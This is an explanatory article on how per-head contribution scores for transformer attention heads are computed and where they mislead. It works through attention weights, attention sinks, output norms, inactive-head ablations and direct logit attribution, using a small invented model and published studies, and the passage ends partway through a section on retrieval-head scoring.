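# What per-head contribution measures reveal about attention heads, and what they miss

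## What is a head's contribution, and how is it laid out by layer?

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, arranged in layers. Researchers often give every head a score and display the scores in a grid called a contribution profile, with one row for each layer and one column for each head. They use the profile to pick out heads for closer study and as evidence that particular heads carry out particular tasks. The meaning of a score depends on how the researcher computed it, and common measures can rank the same heads in different orders because of what a head computes and where its output goes.

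### From text to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), a paper about a tool for inspecting heads, gives examples from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, whose tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". A model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. It then passes the vectors at all positions through a series of layers. After the last layer, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

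*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. One stack of six layers encodes the source sentence, and another stack of six produces the translation. Many language models keep only a version of the second stack, in which each position can draw on itself and on earlier positions. A mask blocks later positions because they hold the tokens that the model has to predict.

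Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). The MLP runs on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Information about earlier words can therefore reach a position only through the heads.

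Heads and MLPs add their results to the vector they take as input rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing of its own and later components work from whatever earlier ones have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later component adds the opposite vector. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads do this. These heads attend mainly to the current token, and their matrices reverse the sign of some of their input.

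After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. The matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final residual stream (the sum of the products of matching entries). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A logit can be any real number, and only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

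### What one head computes

At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by its own three matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, the stream had 512 numbers, each layer had eight heads, and the queries, keys and values had 64 numbers each. They used several heads so that a layer could pick up different kinds of information from different positions, because a single head would average over everything it attends to.

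To produce its output at position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position j that it may attend to. It divides these products by the square root of the key length $d_h$, which keeps them from growing too large, and applies softmax:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

The number $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight that position t gives to position j. The weights at each query position lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, note that the head must therefore distribute a total weight of exactly 1 even when no position holds anything useful.

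The head then combines the values in these proportions, and an output matrix $W_O$ converts the result back to the full length of the stream. For head h in layer l at position t, the output is

$$o_t^{(l,h)} = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}^{(l,h)} \, W_O^{(l,h)} v_j^{(l,h)}$$

The head output is a sum over source positions, in which each term is the value vector multiplied by the output matrix and scaled by the attention weight. In the narrowest sense, this vector is the head's contribution. Every score in a profile reduces it, or something that follows from it, to one number. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use the same formula to study how models find facts in long texts. They keep the terms for each source position separate, so they can distinguish what a head brought in from the relevant passage from what it brought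 in from elsewhere.

Queries and keys enter the formula only through the attention weights. They and the matrices that produce them form the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given where it reads. A head can write something entirely different from the tokens it reads. In an example from Gema and colleagues, a head attends to the words "Eiffel Tower" and writes a vector that raises the logit of the name "Yuki", because the text has linked the person to the place.

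Elhage and colleagues illustrate the same division with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights fixed. If the model has no MLPs, and we ignore the normalisation that real models apply between layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. All the non-linearity in such a model is therefore in the QK circuits.

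There is a technical worry about treating the head as a unit at all. Vaswani and colleagues did not give each head its own output matrix. They joined the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplied the long vector by one large matrix, a step that looks as if it mixes the heads together. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut the large matrix into blocks, one for each head. With two heads whose combined values are $r^1$ and $r^2$,

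$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2$$

The layer's attention output is exactly the sum of the separate head outputs. Software joins the heads because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

### The residual stream as a sum

Since every component adds its output to the stream, the stream at the end equals the embedding $e_t$ plus everything that the heads and the MLPs (whose outputs are $m_t^{(l)}$) have added along the way:

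$$x_t^{\text{final}} = e_t + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} o_t^{(l,h)} + \sum_{l} m_t^{(l)}$$

The logit of token y is $u_y \cdot x_t^{\text{final}}$, where $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for y. Because the unembedding is linear, this logit is the sum of one number for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the prediction in this form in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* and use it as the starting point for locating the components behind a prediction.

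The terms add up, but they are not independent. A head in layer 10 computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 9, and if one of those outputs had been different, the head might have attended elsewhere or written something else. Luger and colleagues found an example in Claude Haiku 3.5. One head, which responds to places, attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The tokens alone did not explain this. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and had written information about Zambia into the stream at that position, where the later head picked it up. The sum includes what each head added but does not show which earlier outputs the head needed in order to add it.

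Some recent models have also dropped the plain sum. Ordinary residual addition gives every update a coefficient of one, and *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes two alternatives. In Attention Residuals, each block of layers receives a weighted combination of the embedding and the earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the content. Hyper-connections keep several residual streams for each token and pass information between them. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, uses Attention Residuals, and *cmHC* (2026) names DeepSeek-V4 as a model with a constrained form of hyper-connections. According to *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), frontier language models have adopted the constrained form.

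A head in such a model still has an output, but later steps rescale or redistribute that output before it gets to the unembedding, and the equation above no longer holds as it stands. With hyper-connections the update from one layer to the next is

$$\mathbf{x}_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,\mathbf{x}_l + H_{\text{post}}^{\top} F_l(H_{\text{pre}}\,\mathbf{x}_l)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_l$ now holds all the streams, $F_l$ is the layer, $H_{\text{pre}}$ merges the streams into one input, $H_{\text{post}}$ spreads the result back over them, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes what was already there. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained and released a model of this kind with 781 million parameters and four streams, since no open one existed. They note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. The four were not interchangeable either. When the researchers set two streams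 to zero and then restored one of them, the repair undid on average between 58 and 84 per cent of the change in the model's predictions, depending on the pair and on which stream they restored.

Most of Kimi K3's layers also differ from the textbook design. Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention, which carries a fixed-size running summary from token to token. These layers have no softmax, so they have no set of attention weights that sums to one.

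### Three meanings of "weight"

The literature uses "weight" for several easily confused quantities. An attention weight is the $\alpha_{t,j}$ above, which the model computes afresh for every input and every pair of positions. The weight matrices, such as $W_O$ and the matrices for queries, keys and values, are parameters learned in training, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Elhage and colleagues mark this difference in their notation table by labelling attention patterns as activations. A head with large entries in its weight matrices can still give an attention weight near zero to the one token that matters in a given sentence.

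People also speak of a head's weight in a result, meaning its share of some total, which depends on what the other components do. Rizwan and colleagues describe how the residual stream adds every layer's output with the same coefficient while the stream grows with depth, so any one layer makes up a shrinking share of it. If every layer adds the same vector, each accounts for a tenth of the sum in a ten-layer model but only a hundredth in a hundred-layer model, even though its output is the same in both.

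A head's share of a logit can also exceed 100 per cent when heads' outputs differ in sign. If one head adds 5 to the logit, another subtracts 4, and nothing else affects it, the total is 1 and the first head's share is 500 per cent. Attention weights can't exceed 100 per cent or be negative, because softmax keeps them between 0 and 1.

### The layer-by-head grid

A profile has one cell for each head, so the encoder of Vaswani and colleagues, with six layers of eight heads, would fill a grid of 48 cells. Gema and colleagues print these grids as heatmaps for two current open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. Each model has two heatmaps side by side, one per scoring method, with red squares around the ten highest-scoring heads. The bright areas differ between the two because the method that Gema and colleagues propose favours late layers, while the older method also picks out heads in the early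 and middle layers.

Only the layer axis of the grid has a meaningful order. Layers run in sequence, so a head in a higher layer can use what a head in a lower layer wrote. Heads within a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so renumbering them (and moving their matrices to match) would not change the model. Head 3 in layer 5 therefore has no special relation to head 3 in layer 6, and a vertical stripe in a heatmap means nothing by itself. The tool by Luger and colleagues is more flexible because it plots heads as points and lets the user put the layer, the head number or any of several computed scores on either axis.

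A cell usually holds an average, because a head has an output at every position of every text. The researcher chooses which positions and texts to average over. Gema and colleagues, for instance, average over the steps at which a model produces a correct answer token. Some scores come from the head's attention weights or its output. Others come from ablation, in which the researcher replaces the head's output with zero or another value and measures the change in the model's output.

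### A small invented model

The following made-up model is small enough to work through by hand. Its residual stream has three coordinates, x, y and z, which all start at zero at the current position. It has three layers, four heads, no MLPs and no normalisation. The unembedding takes the logit of the correct answer straight from x.

| Head | Layer | Attention weight | Position it goes to | What that position yields through the OV circuit | Head output (x, y, z) |
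|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | first token | 0.1 in z | (0, 0, 0.09) |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | an earlier token | 10 in y | (0, 3, 0) |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | current token | 2y in x | (3, 0, 0) |
| D | 3 | 0.2 | current token | −2x in x | (−1.2, 0, 0) |

All the remaining attention falls on positions that write nothing. Head B, for example, gives 0.7 of its attention to such positions.

In layer 1, heads A and B run in parallel. A attends very strongly to the first token, but the vector it reads there is almost zero, so it adds only 0.09 to z. B attends weakly to a position that yields a large vector, and adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 to y. The stream at the current position is now (0, 3, 0.09). In layer 2, head C reads the y that B wrote, doubles it and, with an attention weight of 0.5, adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 to x. The stream becomes (3, 3, 0.09). In layer 3, head D reads x, multiplies it by −2 and adds 0.2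 × (−6) = −1.2 to x. The final stream is (1.8, 3, 0.09), which is the sum of the four head outputs, and the logit of the answer is 1.8.

The invented model leaves out MLPs, following Elhage and colleagues, who analysed attention-only models and left normalisation out of their equations. Head D is a crude version of the sign-reversing heads they describe. The link from B to C is an example of what they call V-composition, where one head's output feeds into a later head's values. Such paths had only a small effect on performance in the two-layer model they studied, although Elhage and colleagues suspected that larger models use them more. In the invented model, the entire positive part of the answer's logit comes through such a path.

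## Does strong attention mean a large contribution?

Head A in the invented model gives 0.9 of its attention to a single token but adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Trained models contain many heads like it, so a profile built from attention weights alone can rank the heads that contribute least at the top. Researchers still build such profiles because the model already computes the weights, and the weights share a scale from 0 to 1.

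### Summaries of attention weights

On a text of T tokens, a head produces a table of weights with one row for each query position and one column for each source position. A profile needs a single number, and one way to get it is to average the weight on the first token:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_{t,1}$$

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as a sink head when its average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose this threshold. The score also misses heads whose attention concentrates on some other token.

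The entropy of a row measures concentration wherever it falls:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j} \ln \alpha_{t,j}$$

Attention entropy is 0 when a head puts all its attention on one position and $\ln n$ when it spreads its attention evenly over $n$ positions. The average over the rows of the attention matrix shows whether a head attends to few positions or many, but not which ones. A head that always attends to the previous token and a head that always attends to the first token both have an entropy near zero.

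The maximum weight has two versions that are easy to confuse. The first takes the largest weight in each row and averages them, which gives much the same information as entropy. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead averages each column and then takes the largest average. A previous-token head scores low on this second version because its target moves with the query, while a head that attends mainly to the same token from every position scores high, whichever token that is.

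The first-token score does not distinguish heads well in some models. Gu and colleagues ran it on texts of 64 tokens and found that 99 per cent of the heads in LLaMA3-8B passed the threshold, as did 97 per cent in Mistral-7B and 77 per cent in the older GPT2-XL. The meaning of the text made little difference, since the LLaMA3-8B figure was still 91 per cent with random tokens as input. But when they repeated one token throughout the text, the figure for the LLaMA and Mistral models fell to zero. These models compute the same hidden state for every copy of an opening run of identical tokens, so the first copy no longer differs from the others. The share of heads over the threshold also tends to fall as texts get longer, which makes scores from texts of different lengths hard to compare.

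### How a head can attend strongly and write almost nothing

An attention sink is a token that draws much attention although it carries little relevant content, and it can do this without affecting the output. The attention score depends on the dot product of a query and a key, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries at later positions. The small angle more than makes up for the short length, so the first token gets a high score and softmax gives it most of the weight.

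However, a token can receive a large attention weight and still have a short value vector. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so multiplying one by a large weight still produces a short vector.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by diffusion, turns this into a bound with the triangle inequality, which states that a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. In the notation used here, with the output matrix included,

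$$\|o_t\| \le \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\,\|W_O v_j\|$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the norm, or length, of a vector. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token that yields a vector of length 0.1 and the remaining 0.1 to tokens that yield vectors of length 1. Its output can't be longer than 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19. If the head had given all its attention to the other tokens, the output could have reached 1.

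Fesser and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction. Suppose a sink takes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V$ (measuring values in the same space as the output). The sink's own value $v_s$ must then satisfy

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $V = 1$, the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.17. Large value vectors could cancel to give a small output, but when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a large value vector there.

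If the sink's value is close to zero, the weight on it works as a volume control. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) rewrites the head's sum to make this visible. Take the first token as the sink, and let $\tilde\alpha_{t,j}$ be the weights on the other tokens, rescaled so that they sum to 1. Then

$$o_t \approx (1-\alpha_{t,1}) \sum_{j=2}^{t} \tilde\alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j$$

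The factor in front can vary by position. A head might put 0.95 of its attention on the first-token sink for most words and 0.2 for the few words it responds to. Its average weight on the sink would then mostly reflect the positions where it contributed little.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues produced a head of this kind by training a one-layer, single-head model on artificial character sequences. Most characters followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare's text, but after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character repeated the one before that trigger. The MLP learned the letter pairs and the head learned the copying. The head attended to the preceding position at the three trigger characters and to the start token, which had the shortest value vector, everywhere else. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with a ReLU function, which lets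 a head give no attention to anything, the sinks disappeared. Gu and colleagues likewise found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalisation. The requirement that the weights sum to 1 therefore looks like at least part of the cause.

However, some sinks have values of ordinary length, so finding a sink in a head does not settle how much the head writes. Fesser and colleagues studied vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, and found two groups of sinks in one large pretrained model. Sinks in the early and middle layers tended to have values less than a fifth as long as the baseline. Deeper layers had sinks with values of ordinary length, which added nearly the same vector to every position that attended to them, an effect Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. The two groups look alike in a picture of the attention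 weights but responded differently to interventions. Setting the value of a sink with a short value to zero changed little in the final layer, whereas removing a broadcasting sink's contribution changed it noticeably. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes a similar shared term in models that process other media as well as text, and reports that turning head outputs further towards the sink's value improved performance.

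### Early corrections: vector norms and attention rollout

Researchers had a correction for this by 2020. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each term in the head's sum instead of the attention weight by itself:

$$\|\alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j\| = \alpha_{t,j}\,\|W_O v_j\|$$

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Kevin Clark and others had earlier found that BERT's heads gave a great deal of attention to the special token that separates two paragraphs, yet changing those weights hardly affected the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed value tended to be shorter where the attention was stronger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The large weights and short vectors largely cancelled, which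 supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to add. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

In BERT, common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), while attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). The OV circuit was thus reducing the contribution of common words, an effect that a plot of attention weights would not show.

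The formula scores one source token at a time. To score a whole head, it is safer to add the terms and then take the length of the sum, because terms can point in opposite directions and cancel. For example, two opposite terms of length 1 have an average length of 1 but add up to zero.

Attention rollout, from the same year, addressed a different weakness of raw weights. By the upper layers, the vector at each position already mixes information from many tokens, so a weight on position 5 in layer 6 is not a weight on the fifth word of the text. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traced the attention back to the input words. They averaged the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer, giving $\bar{W}^{(l)}$, and mixed in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the part of each vector that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. They then multiplied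 the results from layer to layer:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{W}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

Multiplying the matrices adds up every route from an input word to a later position, weighting each route by the product of the weights of its steps. Abnar and Zuidema tested this method, called rollout, on a small six-layer encoder that had to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes and rollout had 0.71. They also compared both methods with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word, on a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. There, rollout had almost no advantage, with a correlation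 of 0.13 compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

Rollout scores input tokens rather than heads, and it weights all heads in a layer equally. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity and noted that one could also follow each head separately. In layer 1 of the invented model, averaging halves the weights of heads A and B, and mixing in the identity halves them again. If A gives no attention to the token that B reads, and B gives none to the first token, the first token gets 0.225 and the token that B reads gets 0.075. Because rollout ignores the values, it scores the token that adds nothing to the answer three times as high as the token that supplies all of it.

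*GMAR* (2025) replaced the plain average with one that weights each head by the size of its gradient. On a vision transformer this brought small gains over rollout. For example, the average loss of confidence when the model is given only the highlighted part of the image fell from 25.8 to 22.1 per cent. Plain averaging is still used, for instance in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which cautions that the propagation it measures is a property of the rollout calculation, not the exact evolution of the model's hidden states. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that in models that mask later positions, rollout favours the first tokens because every position can attend to them, unless the researcher corrects for this.

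### Testing which heads are inactive

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested attention scores and norm scores the same way in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. If a score correctly identifies heads that contribute nothing, switching those heads off should not hurt the model.

They started with six scores. Below, $z_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j} v_j$ is the head's result at position t before it is multiplied by the output matrix, and N is the number of tokens.

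| Score | Formula | Suggests inactivity when |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of first token | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \alpha_{t,1}$ | high |
| Average entropy of the rows | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t H_t$ | low |
| First token's value norm | $\lVert v_1\rVert$ | low |
| Average value norm | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert v_t\rVert$ | low |
| Last token's output norm | $\lVert z_N\rVert$ | low |
| Average output norm | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert z_t\rVert$ | low |

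Each score also has a version relative to the layer, which makes twelve. If $n^{(l,h)}$ is the average output norm of head h in layer l, and the layer has H heads, the relative version is

$$r^{(l,h)} = \frac{n^{(l,h)}}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H} n^{(l,h')}}$$

A value of 0.1 means that the head's output is a tenth as long as the average in its layer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues added this step because raw lengths differ greatly with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value norm of 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. (A proximity share, which measures how close one output comes to the sum it belongs to, is another way of putting heads on a common scale.)

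The test covered 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to about 15 billion parameters. The main benchmark was MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The researchers first used the distribution of scores on MMLU to set thresholds, so that a score would select at most about 30 per cent of heads. Then, for each question, they computed the scores during the forward pass and set the selected heads' outputs to zero before continuing to the next layer. The removed heads could therefore differ from one question to the next. Removing heads in earlier layers also changed the activations used to score heads in later ones.

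Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off an average of 12.18 per cent of heads using the best of the new scores for each model, while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. With the first-token score, the average was 4.61 per cent, so they could not identify more than 7 per cent of all heads as inactive using that score, even though those heads could be switched off. The gap was widest in a version of OLMo 2, where they could switch off 2 per cent of heads using the first-token score and nearly 21 per cent using the output norm. Average output norm relative to the layer ranked first among the twelve scores in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13.

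The two averages somewhat favour the new scores, because the higher one takes the best of eleven scores for each model and the lower one comes from a single score. A fairer comparison exists for three of the models, where the relative output norm alone allowed the removal of 8.6 per cent of heads, against 2.6 per cent for the first-token score. This is still a clear advantage, though a smaller one. However, the first-token score did better in three models, including Qwen2.5-14B, the largest in the study. With only one model of that size, it is hard to tell whether scale is the reason.

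Another, more technical objection is that the researchers measured the head's result before the output matrix, whereas the head output defined earlier comes after it. They left the matrix out because it mixes all the heads into a shared space, where their contributions can cancel. Repeating the test on the same three models with the matrix included gave 8.3 per cent instead of 8.6, so leaving it out made little difference on average.

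### Why agreement between the scores matters

Two scores could allow the same number of heads to be removed but select different heads. To check this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 100 educational web texts and set the thresholds so that each score selected about 10 per cent of the heads. For each pair of scores, they calculated overlap as the number of heads selected by both divided by the number selected by at least one. The highest overlap between any two of the twelve scores was 0.58.

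Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so each score picked roughly 102, and an overlap of 0.58 means that two lists shared about 75. Average output norm and last-token output norm were one of the pairs that reached this overlap, although both measure the length of the same head's output and differ only in the positions they cover. The first-token score overlapped far less with the rest: fewer than 19 per cent of the heads on any other list were also on its list, except for the list made by its own relative version. A claim that some share of a model's heads is inactive therefore means little without the name of the score, and the same share reported in two papers may refer to mostly different heads.

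Whether a head is inactive depends on the input. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code from GitHub. The 12 per cent in the study by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues is an average over questions. The program chose the heads anew for each question, so the figure does not identify a fixed set of heads that one could delete permanently. The average was higher on two other benchmarks, at 21 per cent on PIQA, which tests everyday physics, and 14 per cent on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to.

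The output norm was at least more consistent across benchmarks than first-token attention. To select 15 per cent of the heads in an OLMo 2 model, the researchers had to set the first-token threshold at 0.077 for MMLU and 0.265 for PIQA, and the selected heads shifted from late layers to early ones. With the relative output norm, the thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435, and the selected heads were spread over the layers in much the same way. In all these tests, the model's answer was read from a single forward pass. When a model writes a long text, wrongly removing one head can spoil everything that follows, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues left that case for later work.

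### The invented model under both measures

In the table below, the attention weight is each head's weight on the position it reads from, and the output norm is the length of the vector it writes.

| Head | Attention weight | Output norm | Norm relative to layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 1.94 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |

From strongest to weakest attention, the heads are A, C, B and D. B and C tie for the largest output norm, followed by D and then A. A's output norm is 6 per cent of its layer's average, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag A as inactive. Switching A off would indeed leave the answer's logit at 1.8. C and D both score 1 on this relative measure because each is the only head in its layer, so the measure can't compare them.

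The norm better measures how much a head writes, but it ignores direction. Head D's output has a norm of 1.2 and lowers the correct answer's logit, but it would have the same norm if it pointed the opposite way and raised that logit. Distinguishing these cases requires projecting the output onto the answer's direction.

The norm also doesn't show whether anything uses the output. Head B's output reaches the answer only through C. If we removed C, the norm of B's output would still be 3, but the answer's logit would be zero.

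Kobayashi and colleagues found the same limit in a real system that translated German into English. They picked the head with the largest average norm and checked whether the German word it drew most from was the right match for an English word. In four of five training runs, it was a good match for the English word the model had just taken in, with error rates of about 24 to 26 per cent. For the English word the model was about to produce, the error rate was 87 per cent.

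## Does a head push the output toward the answer?

Direct logit attribution shows whether a head raises or lowers the answer's logit, which the output norm does not. It projects each head's output onto the direction in the residual stream that raises that logit. The score is in logits, so a reader can compare it with the model's final output.

### Splitting a logit among the heads

The logit of token y is a sum with one term for each component. The term for head h in layer l is the dot product of the head's output with $u_y$, the token's row of the unembedding matrix:

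$$\text{DLA}^{(l,h)}(y) = u_y \cdot o_t^{(l,h)}$$

In the invented model, the answer's logit equals x, so $u_y$ is (1, 0, 0) and each head's score is the x coordinate of its output. Heads A and B get 0, C gets +3 and D gets −1.2, and the four scores add up to the logit of 1.8. D's score now has the right sign. But B gets the same score as A, even though C depends on B. The method estimates only an output's direct effect on the logits, excluding any effect through later components, and B affects the logits only through C.

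A single logit can mislead, because only the differences between logits matter. A head that raised all of them by 5 would score +5 and do nothing. Researchers therefore often choose a rival token y′ and score the difference:

$$(u_y - u_{y'}) \cdot o_t^{(l,h)}$$

The score depends on the choice of rival, because any equal change to the answer's and rival's logits cancels out. A head that raises the logits of all first names equally gets zero when the rival is another name, but a large positive score when the rival is "the".

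Real models also normalise the final stream before they apply the unembedding. In many recent models, this step (RMSNorm) divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, $\rho$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number from a vector $\gamma$. Since $\rho$ depends on all the components together, the logit no longer splits neatly among them. The usual remedy is to record $\rho$ while the model runs and then treat it as a constant:

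$$\frac{(\gamma \odot u_y) \cdot o_t^{(l,h)}}{\rho}$$

Here $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses a sum of this kind to split predictions among very small components. With the scale fixed, the contributions add up exactly to the logit the model produced on that run.

Contributions computed with a fixed $\rho$ do not show how the logit would change if an output changed, because $\rho$ would change too. Suppose the invented model divided its final stream by the stream's length, which is about 3.5. C would then contribute 0.86, D −0.34 and B still 0, giving a logit of 0.51. But if we erased B's output from the final stream and left the outputs of C and D as they were, the length would fall to 1.8 and the logit would nearly double, to 1.0. B lowers the logit by making the stream longer, but an attribution with a fixed scale gives B a contribution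 of 0.

When Oskin removed components from trained models, the residual stream shrank, the normalisation divided it by a smaller number, and all the logits grew. On GPT-2, the answer's logit rose even when the removed components had been pushing it up. Oskin switched to measuring the margin between the answer's logit and that of its strongest competitor, where a shift common to all tokens cancels out.

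### Named heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known use of the logit difference is in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The score is the logit of the indirect object (Mary) minus the logit of the repeated subject (John). GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, does this easily. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) reran the task with 16 names and found an average difference of 3.73, which makes the correct name about 42 times as likely as the other.

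Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups. Four of the groups act at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do | Direct contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to the indirect object and copy it | positive |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | attend to names and write against them | negative |
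| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | copy the name mainly when the name movers are missing | small in a normal run |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers' attention away from the subject | near zero |

The name movers and negative name movers would stand out in a profile of direct contributions, with opposite signs. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident, since confident mistakes produce a high loss in training.

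The S-inhibition heads are much like head B. They write information that changes the name movers' queries, so their effect runs through the name movers' attention and hardly appears in the direct scores. Wang and colleagues had to find the name movers first, because they identified the S-inhibition heads by checking which earlier heads influenced the name movers.

Munigety checked the heads by activation patching. For pairs of prompts that differed only in the names, Munigety ran the model on both, copied one head's activation at the last position from the first run into the second, and measured how much of the difference between the two runs this restored. Head 9.9 alone restored 102 per cent, which is possible because other heads push the opposite way. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 had the next highest values, and 10.7 had a strongly negative one. Munigety calls 10.7 a backup head, but the negative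 value fits its original label, negative name mover, because a backup name mover would push toward the correct name.

### Scoring retrieval heads by what they write

IOI prompts are one sentence long, and the researcher knows in advance which word matters. Gema and colleagues extended direct attribution to texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, in which the model has to find one relevant statement, called the needle. They used a benchmark called NoLiMa, where the model must work from the needle's meaning and cannot rely on matching words. Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring or LOCOS, takes the term that a head adds from each source position j and projects it onto the answer:

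$$\phi_{t,j} = u_{y_t} \cdot \left(\alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j\right)$$

It then compares the needle, which has n tokens, with the rest of the text, where $N_t$ is the total number of positions available:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{n}{N_t - n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle, so a head that raises the answer's logit by the same amount from every position scores zero. A head's final score is the average over the correct answer tokens.

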